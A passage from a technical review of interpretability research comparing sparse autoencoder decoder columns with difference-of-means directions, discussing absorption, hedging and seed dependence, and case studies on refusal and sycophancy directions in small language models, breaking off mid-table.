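In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) treat class vectors as feature directions without computing any averages, in both toy classifiers and image networks. Their toy classifier uses one matrix, the encoder, to map its inputs into a narrow hidden layer and a separate matrix to compute the class scores. Training could have made the two quite different, but the encoder columns for inputs of the same class came to share roughly one direction, and the class vector aligned with it. Stevinson and colleagues report this as an observation and give no cosine for it.

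If the classes in that toy classifier are statistically alike and their columns are spread evenly around zero, the difference of means matches the column and so should also match the class vector.

For image networks, Stevinson and colleagues read the class features directly from the last layer's weights, which they note avoids the errors of probes and sparse autoencoders. They do not compare these vectors with class averages, and the results on neural collapse give little reason to assume a match. They trained their main image networks with AdamW, the optimiser that produced an implied cosine of only 0.70 on FashionMNIST, and stopped when accuracy on held-out images no longer improved. The narrowest versions had five classes per dimension. In one variation, they started from a network pretrained on millions of photographs. Its class vectors ended up about equally spaced, which they interpret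 as neural collapse, but equal spacing doesn't show where the class averages point.

### Labels as the most favourable case

Even a perfect match in the last layer would be limited evidence about features in general, because the features here are the training labels. Training adjusts both the activations and the class vectors to separate exactly these classes. Every image has exactly one label, and the researcher computes the averages with the same labels that the network was trained on. By contrast, a language model's loss has no term for a feature such as "the text is in French" in a middle layer. That feature shares the layer with many others and may have no single weight vector of its own.

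Collapse can remove other features from the layer. If all dog images converge to one activation in the last layer, the difference of means between images of dogs on grass and dogs on sand shrinks to zero, even if earlier layers had directions for grass and sand.

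## Whether a sparse autoencoder's columns are the network's features

A classifier's class vectors are weights that the network uses, but in the middle layers of a language model, the vector to compare with a difference of means is usually a decoder column of a sparse autoencoder, which is only an estimate of a direction the network uses. Even if the two agree, both could be wrong in the same way.

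### What the training objective rewards

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *x* into a list of latent values, *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), and uses them to build a reconstruction, *x̂* = *b* + *W*ₐ*z*. Here *W*ₑ contains the encoder vectors, *W*ₐ contains the decoder columns, and *b*ₑ and *b* are constants. In the classic design, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …).

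The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with strength λ. Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. The objective doesn't include the network's own features, so the columns can match them only if those features' directions happen to give the best trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

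An example with a layer of two numbers shows when this is the case. Suppose French adds (1, 0) and dog adds (0, 1). With these two directions as columns, a French text needs one latent with a value of 1, so the penalty is λ. The columns (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) also rebuild every activation exactly, but a French text then needs two latents at 0.71 each, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both sets have the same reconstruction error, but the true directions have the lower penalty.

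A French text about a dog has a lower penalty with the rotated columns (1.41) than with the true ones (2). If a share *s* of the texts with at least one feature have both, the average penalty is 1 + *s* with the true columns and 1.41 with the rotated ones, so the true columns have the lower average only if *s* is below 41%. An autoencoder with a third latent available can reduce the penalty further by keeping both true columns and adding (0.71, 0.71) for the combination. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites earlier work on this effect, in which an autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle".

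### A theorem for features that rarely meet

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that activations can determine the feature directions even when there are more features than dimensions. Apart from technical conditions on lengths, their theorem requires that:

- each activation is a sum of a small, fixed number of features at most, all with positive values;
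- a feature that is present has a substantial value on average;
- the feature directions are nearly perpendicular;
- for any two features, the share of inputs with one that also have the other is far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features.

Under these conditions, there is a smallest set of directions that explains the data. Any other explanation that meets the conditions contains the same directions, up to a small error, or splits some of them into groups of directions whose weighted sums recover the originals. This result concerns the data, not any particular autoencoder. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the directions if the directions are random and similar conditions hold.

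The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest condition to satisfy. With 10,000 features, co-occurrence must be far below 1%, so if "December" appears in 60% of the passages that mention Christmas, that pair alone violates the limit. The limit also seems to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

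A difference of means also does well under these conditions. If each input has at most five binary features, all about equally common, and each feature appears in at most 0.1% of the inputs that contain any other, then the difference of means is close to the true direction. Among the inputs that contain a given feature, the fractions that also contain each of the other features add up to at most 4. Each fraction is at most 0.001, so their squares add up to at most 0.004. If the columns are perpendicular, the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction is then at least about 0.998. So the theorem guarantees that the columns are identifiable in a setting where a difference of means would also find them, given labels.

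### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Real features co-occur far more often, and sparse autoencoders then fail in several known ways. One is splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, for latents that indicate a word's first letter. One autoencoder had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" instead of a single latent for "starts with L".

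Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation of words that start with L, and shifts the second number of every word's activation up by 0.5 for uppercase and down by 0.5 for lowercase. An uppercase L word then has the activation (1, 0.5). A unit-length column in that direction rebuilds it with one latent at 1.12, whereas separate columns for letter and case would need latents at 1 and 0.5. The single latent has a lower sparsity penalty, so the autoencoder ends up with one column along (1, 0.5) for uppercase L words and another along (1, −0.5) for lowercase ones. If uppercase is equally common among L words and other words, the difference of means for "starts with L" is still (1, 0). The columns differ from it because they represent more specific features, and adding them gives a vector in the same direction as the difference of means.

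In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general feature. In one Gemma autoencoder, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to forms of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues switched latent 1085 off, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. This effect disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from the latent's column. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested.

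Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for "short". The word "short" always has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). Two latents whose columns match these directions would incur a sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent with the column (0.71, 0.71) incurs a penalty of only 1.41 and reconstructs the activation without error, provided the general latent stays off. The specific latent's column therefore turns towards the general one, which doesn't move.

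The difference of means for "short" also shifts toward the general S direction. If 10% of other words start with S, subtracting their average from the average for "short" leaves (0.9, 1). This is almost exactly the absorbed column, but neither matches (0, 1), the direction the network adds for "short" itself. A researcher can correct the difference of means by comparing "short" only with other S words, which cancels the first number, but can't correct the sparse autoencoder this way. For the general feature, the difference of means still matches the general column because "short" is one of many S words and barely affects their average, even though that column's latent doesn't activate on "short".

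An autoencoder too narrow to give every feature its own latent can mix several features into one latent's column, which is called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features. Feature 1 was present in a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 appeared only with feature 1, in 20% of those cases. The latent's column contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. Mixing in some of feature 2 lowers the squared error because the latent can then partly reconstruct both features.

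A difference of means contains almost the same mixture. Suppose the latent were binary and fired exactly when feature 1 was present. The column with the smallest squared error would then be the covariance of the activation with the latent divided by the latent's variance, which equals the difference of means. That difference is feature 1's direction plus 0.2 times feature 2's. The trained latent's column differs slightly because the latent's value also rises when feature 2 is present.

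| Example | Column with the true direction | Difference of means with the true direction | Column with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, "starts with L" | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Absorption, "short" | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| Hedging, feature 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The table gives cosines for the three toy examples. For absorption and hedging, the two methods' directions are far closer to each other than either is to the network's feature direction. A high cosine between them therefore can't rule out absorption or hedging.

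The two methods give different directions in a wider autoencoder, where each feature has its own latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that training recovers both features' directions when the features are merely correlated. The difference of means still mixes them.

A strong sparsity penalty can also prevent hedging in a single latent if the correlation is weak and positive. It doesn't help when the correlation is negative. In that case, both the column and the difference of means pick up a negative component of the other feature.

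To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and trained it further, along with a copy that had no added latents. If the old columns contained parts of missing features, they should shift along the new columns as those features get their own latents. The shift was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it stayed above the level expected from noise even with 65,536. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent whose column shifted most along the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

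Making an autoencoder wider therefore reduces hedging, but it increases absorption. No single width avoids both.

### Tests with known directions

In artificial data the true features are known, so an autoencoder's columns can be compared with them directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features independently active in each input. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any column.

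They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. Since the features are independent, the difference of means for each feature would converge on its direction. About 200 examples containing a feature would give a cosine of about 0.95 with its direction, by the sampling formula for independent features. Computing a difference of means requires labels, which the autoencoders didn't have.

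*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a column may nearly match a feature's direction even though its latent never responds to the feature. Bal trained a small autoencoder of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, with 32 features and 8 hidden units, and found that it stored 22 of the features. Bal then trained TopK sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on its hidden layer and matched each stored feature to the column with the highest cosine, ignoring the sign. With four latents active at a time, every stored feature had a column with a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, didn't fire once in 500 inputs containing their feature.

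Both cases arose because the small autoencoder had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. For one such pair, features 1 and 8, the sparse autoencoder had learned only one column, pointing along feature 1. Its latent fired for feature 1 but never for feature 8, because ReLU removes negative values. The column's signed cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997. A difference of means for feature 8 would point in almost exactly the opposite direction to the column, so a comparison that kept the sign would have caught the mismatch. Three other silent matches, in a sparse autoencoder with 13 active latents, had the same cause.

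The abstract gives a much worse figure, that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar have inactive latents. This comes from an earlier run with 13 active latents, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. But on average only about 11% of the features passed the bar at that setting, so most of the features matched to those 17 can't have passed, and Bal names only one that did. When Bal retrained with the same settings and stricter control of randomness, 18 of the 22 features passed and three of their latents never fired, so the counts for this setting are clearly unstable. The setting also allows 13 active latents when only one or two features are typically present, and allowing four worked much better in both runs.

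### Different starting weights, different columns

When the feature directions aren't known, researchers can still check whether two training runs produce the same columns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder column. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 latents each and shared only 30% of them. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, had 32,000 latents each and shared 42%.

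The problem persists with more runs. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents or letting more of them fire reduced it. Autoencoders trained with the classic sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. The ranking was reversed on artificial data, where TopK recovered the most directions.

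An unshared column can still be right. Many unshared latents had clear meanings, and two autoencoders that are each too narrow for all the features could have found different subsets of them. Two runs can also agree on a wrong column, because hedging and absorption follow from the data and the objective, which both runs share. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

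Computing a difference of means involves no random initialization, so the same activations and labels always give the same vector. Its cosine with the best-matching column can still change between autoencoders trained from different seeds. Researchers who use only one autoencoder can't tell how much the seed contributed to a low cosine.

### Columns held near random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well a sparse autoencoder performs when its decoder columns can't move far from their random starting directions. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. In one version, they fixed the columns at their starting directions and trained everything else. In another, each column could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

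| Decoder columns | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of at least 0.8 with the start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 with the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at the start | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The accuracy column shows how well one latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or language, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others. In another test, a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict when the latent fires. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the version held to a cosine of 0.8 and 90% for the version without that constraint.

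Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the columns are the network's features. Even a fully random set contains latents that identify a concept fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance. The columns also moved little early in ordinary training. After 5 to 10% of training, when reconstruction had nearly levelled off, most still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with their starting directions.

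But a constraint of 0.8 still lets columns align with features much better than random columns do. In 2,304 dimensions, a random column is almost perpendicular to any given feature. If it moves as far toward the feature as the constraint allows, it becomes 0.8 times its start plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The nearly frozen autoencoder may therefore have learned a good deal about the features. With a constraint of 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.31. Fixed columns can't move toward the feature at all, and they did much worse at reconstruction and editing.

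Training also helped more consistently than you would expect from the headline comparison. Across two models and three layers, the autoencoder trained without constraints beat the constrained versions by a statistically significant margin on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, on single latents in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

Random columns also provide a baseline for comparisons with a difference of means. The best match among 73,728 random columns in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of just under 0.1, so a best-match cosine of 0.3 is well above chance. The typical cosine for a single random pair, about 0.02, is too low a baseline because the best match is picked from many columns. Tests on artificial data can also supply an upper limit. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" whose columns are the true directions, alongside versions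 with random weights or shuffled columns.

### Features on curves and surfaces

Some features have no single direction for a column to match. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts with many values. They found the familiar circle of weekdays, and also found colours on a curved surface with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

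A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" for the case where a few columns span the plane or space that contains the shape, and the same latents describe every point on it. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the shape, so a circle of days might get a column for each day. Trained autoencoders tend to mix the two, with many overlapping latents of uneven width. On artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, capture worked best with about four active latents. Tiling may explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a circle can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways.

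A difference of means gives a single direction, which depends on the labels. Suppose the seven days of the week are vectors spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and each day has a column in its direction. Subtracting the average of the other six days from Monday gives 7/6 of the Monday vector, so its cosine with the Monday column is 1. Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives a vector whose cosine with the Tuesday column is 0.43. If the label is "mentions a day of the week", the seven days cancel and the difference of means is zero, even though the layer represents which day it is.

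Chords also pass through points that the network may never produce. The midpoint of the chord from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre of the circle, while every day is at a distance of 1. Neither a chord nor a single column describes the whole circle, so a fair comparison of the methods would check whether the differences between several days span the same plane as the group of columns. Finding that group is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues recover it on artificial data by looking at which latents tend to fire together or exclude one another, but they warn that latents with mixed meanings make this unreliable in real models.

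### What newer training methods repair

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. If the smallest set contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short", because no more specific latent in that set can replace it. But the smallest set is a very narrow autoencoder, so it hedges more.

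Absorption and hedging push a general latent's encoder vector in opposite directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance them in a Matryoshka autoencoder by giving the smaller nested sets of latents less weight in training. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested sets and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This version was better than both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka designs at identifying concepts with few latents and at avoiding splitting, but it wasn't better on every test. They also show that a single weight can't always balance absorption and hedging for all features.

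The sparsity method also matters. In Bal's first experiments, with about four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 stored features in each of three runs, while the classic penalty recovered 77% on average. The classic penalty also made latent values too small. Correcting this raised them by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of the excess reconstruction error, without changing any column. Chen and colleagues report that their method, which adjusts each latent's threshold to control how often it fires, was more stable across seeds than TopK on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The classic penalty was more stable than their method in three of their four comparisons.

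*SynthSAEBench* tests several autoencoder designs on 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. Its autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real ones always have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best columns on average, while matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor columns. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and got a different ranking. In their runs, the average cosine between a true direction and its best-matching column was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and only 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka. How well a design does relative to the others evidently depends on how it is trained.

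The best latents in *SynthSAEBench* reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting their features, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Logistic regression probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction, so curved features can't explain the gap. The probes had a large advantage, though, because each was trained on labels for its feature, while the autoencoders were trained without labels.

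## How closely the directions match in language models

We can write any difference of means in a language model exactly in terms of a sparse autoencoder's decoder columns. This shows when a single column can match the difference.

### A difference of means as a sum of columns

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction always misses part of the activation. If we call the missing part *e*, every activation satisfies

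*x* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*.

Now average both sides over the inputs with the label, do the same for the inputs without it, and subtract. The constant *b* cancels, which leaves

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Δ*z*₁*d*₁ + Δ*z*₂*d*₂ + … + Δ*e*.

Here Δ*z*₁ is the average value of latent 1 on inputs with the label minus its average on inputs without it, and Δ*e* is the same difference for the error. The identity holds for any label and any sparse autoencoder, even a badly trained one, because *e* is whatever the reconstruction leaves out. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the latent part of this sum to find which latents make up a model's refusal direction.

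A single column can match the difference of means closely only if its latent accounts for most of the change, or if the other columns that change point in similar directions. Suppose *k* latents change by the same amount, the error doesn't change, and the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each column then has a cosine of 1/√*k* with the difference of means, which is 0.71 for two latents and 0.32 for ten. Better labels or more data won't raise this cosine, but overlap between the columns will. If every pair of columns has a cosine of *c*, each column's cosine with the difference of means becomes √((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k*), which is 0.61 for ten latents with *c* = 0.3.

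A high cosine doesn't guarantee that the latent contributes anything. Bal found columns that almost matched a feature but whose latents never fired, so Δ*z* was zero for them. Bal also measured how specifically switching off a latent affected its feature. Across two of Bal's sparse autoencoders, this specificity had a correlation of 0.66 with the column's cosine, so the cosine accounted for less than half of its variation. A comparison with a difference of means should report Δ*z* for the matched latent as well as the cosine.

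### How high a cosine has to be

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Among 16,384 random columns, the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine of a little under 0.07, so a best match of 0.05 is no better than chance.

Comparing directions in real activations requires a stricter baseline because the activations vary much more along some directions than others. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes what all activations share, but the averages of almost any two groups of texts will still differ somewhat along the directions of greatest variation. Decoder columns also tend to lie partly along these directions because the autoencoder has to reconstruct that variation.

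Suppose the difference of means and all 16,384 columns each have half of their squared length in the same 16 dimensions, and are otherwise unrelated. A typical cosine is then about 0.12 in absolute value, and the best match is about 0.4, so a best match of 0.3 in such a layer would not be evidence that the column represents the label.

One control is to compare the best match with the cosines of all the other columns in the dictionary. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) did this in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* for a refusal gradient, which is not a difference of means, and the top latents were clear outliers. Another control is to shuffle the labels and recompute the difference of means many times, which shows how close a match sampling noise alone would produce in that layer. The strictest control uses real but unrelated labels, such as formal and informal text. If the supposed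 refusal column matches the difference of means for formality almost as well as the one for refusal, the match has little to do with refusal.

A cosine above chance also doesn't make two vectors equivalent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the latents of two sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. When the cosine between decoder columns was above 0.5, it predicted well how similarly the latents fired, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. For refusal, every reported cosine between a decoder column and a difference of means is below 0.5.

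### Refusal

Refusal is the best-studied case because Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions controls it in many chat models. The formula in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives a separate difference for every layer and every token position after the instruction, and researchers usually search for the one that works best. A fair comparison would use a decoder column from the same layer as the chosen difference.

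In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took the refusal direction from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their sparse autoencoders had 32 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions for Gemma, and 8 times as many for Llama. At every layer, they picked the ten latents whose columns had the highest cosines with the refusal direction, then kept those with the largest estimated effect on whether the model began a refusal.

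They called a latent a refusal latent if it appeared for all seven kinds of harmful request they tested, and a harm latent if it appeared for only some. The refusal latents had an average cosine of 0.23 with the refusal direction, and the harm latents 0.19. These averages are hard to interpret because selecting latents for high cosines raised them, but many of the latents came from a different layer than the refusal direction, which probably lowered them.

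The dictionary as a whole matches the refusal direction much more closely than any of these columns does. In Gemma, the direction rebuilt from all the latents had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chat data. If Yeo and colleagues rebuilt the direction in the usual way, by subtracting average reconstructions, any part of the original that is perpendicular to the rebuilt direction must come from Δ*e*. This perpendicular part makes up 26% of the squared length at a cosine of 0.86 and 4% at 0.98. So the columns together contain most of the refusal direction, although each of the selected ones is far from it. If the columns were perpendicular to each other and each had a cosine of 0.23 with the direction, it would take about 19 of them to account for all of it.

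How widely the direction is spread across latents depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on layer 13 of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, one using general text and the other using chat conversations. They computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of instructions. With the chat-trained autoencoder, the three values of Δ*z* largest in magnitude were 1.55, 0.92 and −0.79. The first two latents fire at the end of harmful requests, and the third fires at the end of harmless ones.

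If those three columns were perpendicular and nothing else changed, the first would have a cosine of 0.79 with the difference of means. The same calculation for the autoencoder trained on general text gives 0.67. The actual cosines are probably lower, since many smaller changes also contribute. Kissane and colleagues plot the cosines without stating their values. The chat-trained autoencoder had a column much closer to the refusal direction than any column of the general-text autoencoder. More than 32 columns from the general-text autoencoder were needed to approximate the direction better than that one column did.

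The best match also had a different meaning in each dictionary. In the one trained on general text, it often fired on words such as "bomb", wherever they occurred. In the chat-trained one, it fired mostly at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for an autoencoder to learn a latent for them. They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so some of the difference between the dictionaries may come from the random starting weights.

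In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a factual question, it either declines, usually with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", or gives a wrong answer. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents to compare 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers at the model's last layer.

Latent 2191 ranked in the top eight on three measures: how strongly the encoder responds to a trained probe's direction, how well the decoder column aligns with that probe, and how much more the latent fires on refusals. Its decoder column promotes the word "As". Kazei compared this column, and a vector optimised to make the model begin a refusal, with the difference of means and several probes. All the cosines between the two groups were between 0.09 and 0.27, including the one between latent 2191's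 column and the difference of means. The best match among 32,768 random columns in this layer's 2,048 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09, so the lowest cosine in the range is no better than the best random match.

The identity suggests that the match is poor because at least six other latents also changed with the label. One that marks a hedge about the present moment fired on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers, and one for formal, deferential language fired on 97% and 40%. If all seven latents changed equally and their columns were perpendicular, the difference of means would have a cosine of at most 0.38 with any one of those columns. The difference of means also promoted words such as "current" and "present", even when Kazei compared only questions about events after the model's training data ended. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane of the two directions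 along which the activations varied most. Latent 2191's column lay mostly outside the high-variance directions, since no combination of the 16 leading components used for the probe had a cosine above 0.37 with it.

Another problem is that Kazei fitted the main probes, and apparently computed the class averages, after the model's final normalisation step, whereas the sparse autoencoder was built for activations before that step. The normalisation multiplies each number by its own learned factor, which changes the angles between directions. A probe refitted before the normalisation had a cosine of only 0.49 with the original probe, so computing the averages there could also considerably change how well their difference matches the column. The sparse autoencoder also came from the base version of the model and explained only half of the variance in these activations, so Δ*e* may be large.

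| Study | Model and layer | Latents | How the latents were chosen | Cosine of a column with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, layer 13 | 32,768 | Highest cosine | Plotted, not stated |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B; directions from layers 15 and 11, latents from all layers | 32 and 8 per dimension | High cosine, then estimated effect on refusal | 0.23 (refusal latents), 0.19 (harm latents), on average |
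| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B, last layer | 32,768 | High on three rankings | Between 0.09 and 0.27 |

This is very little evidence. Only two of the three studies report cosines, one as averages across layers and the other as a range. Neither gives the cosine between a difference of means and its best-matching column in the same layer, before any normalisation. All the models are small, and all three studies are about refusal, so they don't show how well the two directions match for truth, the language of a text or personality traits.

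### Sycophancy

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) reports which columns make up each vector, but not their cosines with it. Its refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini came from comparing the model's weights with those of a version edited to stop refusing, so it wasn't a difference of means. An algorithm that approximates a vector with a few columns picked two latents, one that fires on warnings about obscene content and one that fires on apologies. The same two latents also had the largest increases in average value from harmless to harmful texts. The harmful/harmless label thus seems to have captured both the content of the request and the style of the reply.

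The sycophancy vector was a true difference of means, computed at layer 20 from multiple-choice answers that did or didn't agree with the user. The algorithm approximated it with three latents. One fires on answers, including some wrong ones, one fires on repeated phrases, and one fires after the answer to a multiple-choice question. None of them is obviously about pleasing the user. The latent for repeated phrases fired most strongly on the correct option in 56% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but this pattern didn't hold for a second set of questions.

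A vector rebuilt from the three latents steered Phi-3 less effectively than the original. In two Gemma models, no small set of latents reproduced the sycophancy vector's effect at all. This could mean that sycophancy isn't a single feature in these models, or that their sparse autoencoders had no latent for it.

### A dictionary made of averages

In an early study, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) avoided much of this ambiguity by choosing a task whose relevant properties are known. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over the sentences with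 that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus one of these vectors for each attribute.

The averages worked well as features. To make GPT-2 treat "Mary" as a different name, Makelov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the vector for the new name. Across the parts of the network and the attributes they tested, more than 80% of such edits led to the same prediction as swapping in activations from a sentence that actually had the new value. This is good evidence that a difference of means can capture something the network uses. But the three attributes vary independently in the generated sentences, which removes the main source of contamination, correlation between attributes. For other data, Makelov and colleagues recommend regression on all the attributes.

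Sparse autoencoders did worse on the same tests. Those trained on the task's sentences could change the order of the names, but they had to alter more latents to do it, while the averages needed only a single swap. Those trained on web text often had to alter 32 or more latents, and did about as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the task with their columns frozen in random directions. Makelov and colleagues compared how well the dictionaries worked for reconstruction, editing and explanation, so these results don't give the angles between the two kinds of direction.

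Two of the failures that Makelov and colleagues found have implications for angles. In one part of the network, the activations contain both names, and removing either one affects the output by a similar amount. But the vectors for the non-repeated names are slightly longer, and the sparse autoencoders learned latents for many of those names but for few of the repeated ones. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors in the activations, more latents for the repeated names appeared. They call this occlusion. The difference of means for an occluded name captures something the network uses, but there may be no single column that matches it.

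The other failure concerns the order of the names. This feature has only two values, but the sparse autoencoders split it into ten or more latents, each of which fires on a small group of sentences and has no evident meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, Makelov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder with enough latents, placed at random in a suitable way, has a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cluster. Splitting can therefore lower the training loss even with unlimited data.

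The cosine can stay high even when a feature is split across several latents. If ten latents split one feature and their columns all have a cosine of 0.8 with its direction, but are otherwise unrelated, each column has a cosine of about 0.82 with the difference of means. Each latent would miss nine tenths of the examples, but its column would still point in nearly the right direction.

Kissane and colleagues later took a similar approach with refusal, using the difference of means as a "ground truth" for judging sparse autoencoders. This standard is weaker than Makelov's averages because harmful and harmless instructions differ in many ways that nobody has labelled or balanced. A sparse autoencoder could therefore score badly because it separated features that the difference of means combines.

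### Rebuilding concept vectors from selected latents

Some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to remove noise from the difference of means. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep only the latents whose average values differ most between the two groups and set the rest to zero. They rebuild each activation from the remaining latents, add back the original reconstruction error, and recompute the difference of means. The new vector keeps the largest Δ*z* terms in the identity and all of Δ*e*, but drops the smaller Δ*z* terms.

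The test used layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents. For each of six concepts, the table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of 50 answers that showed the intended behaviour.

| Concept | Original difference of means | Denoised, best of four settings | Denoised, average of four settings |
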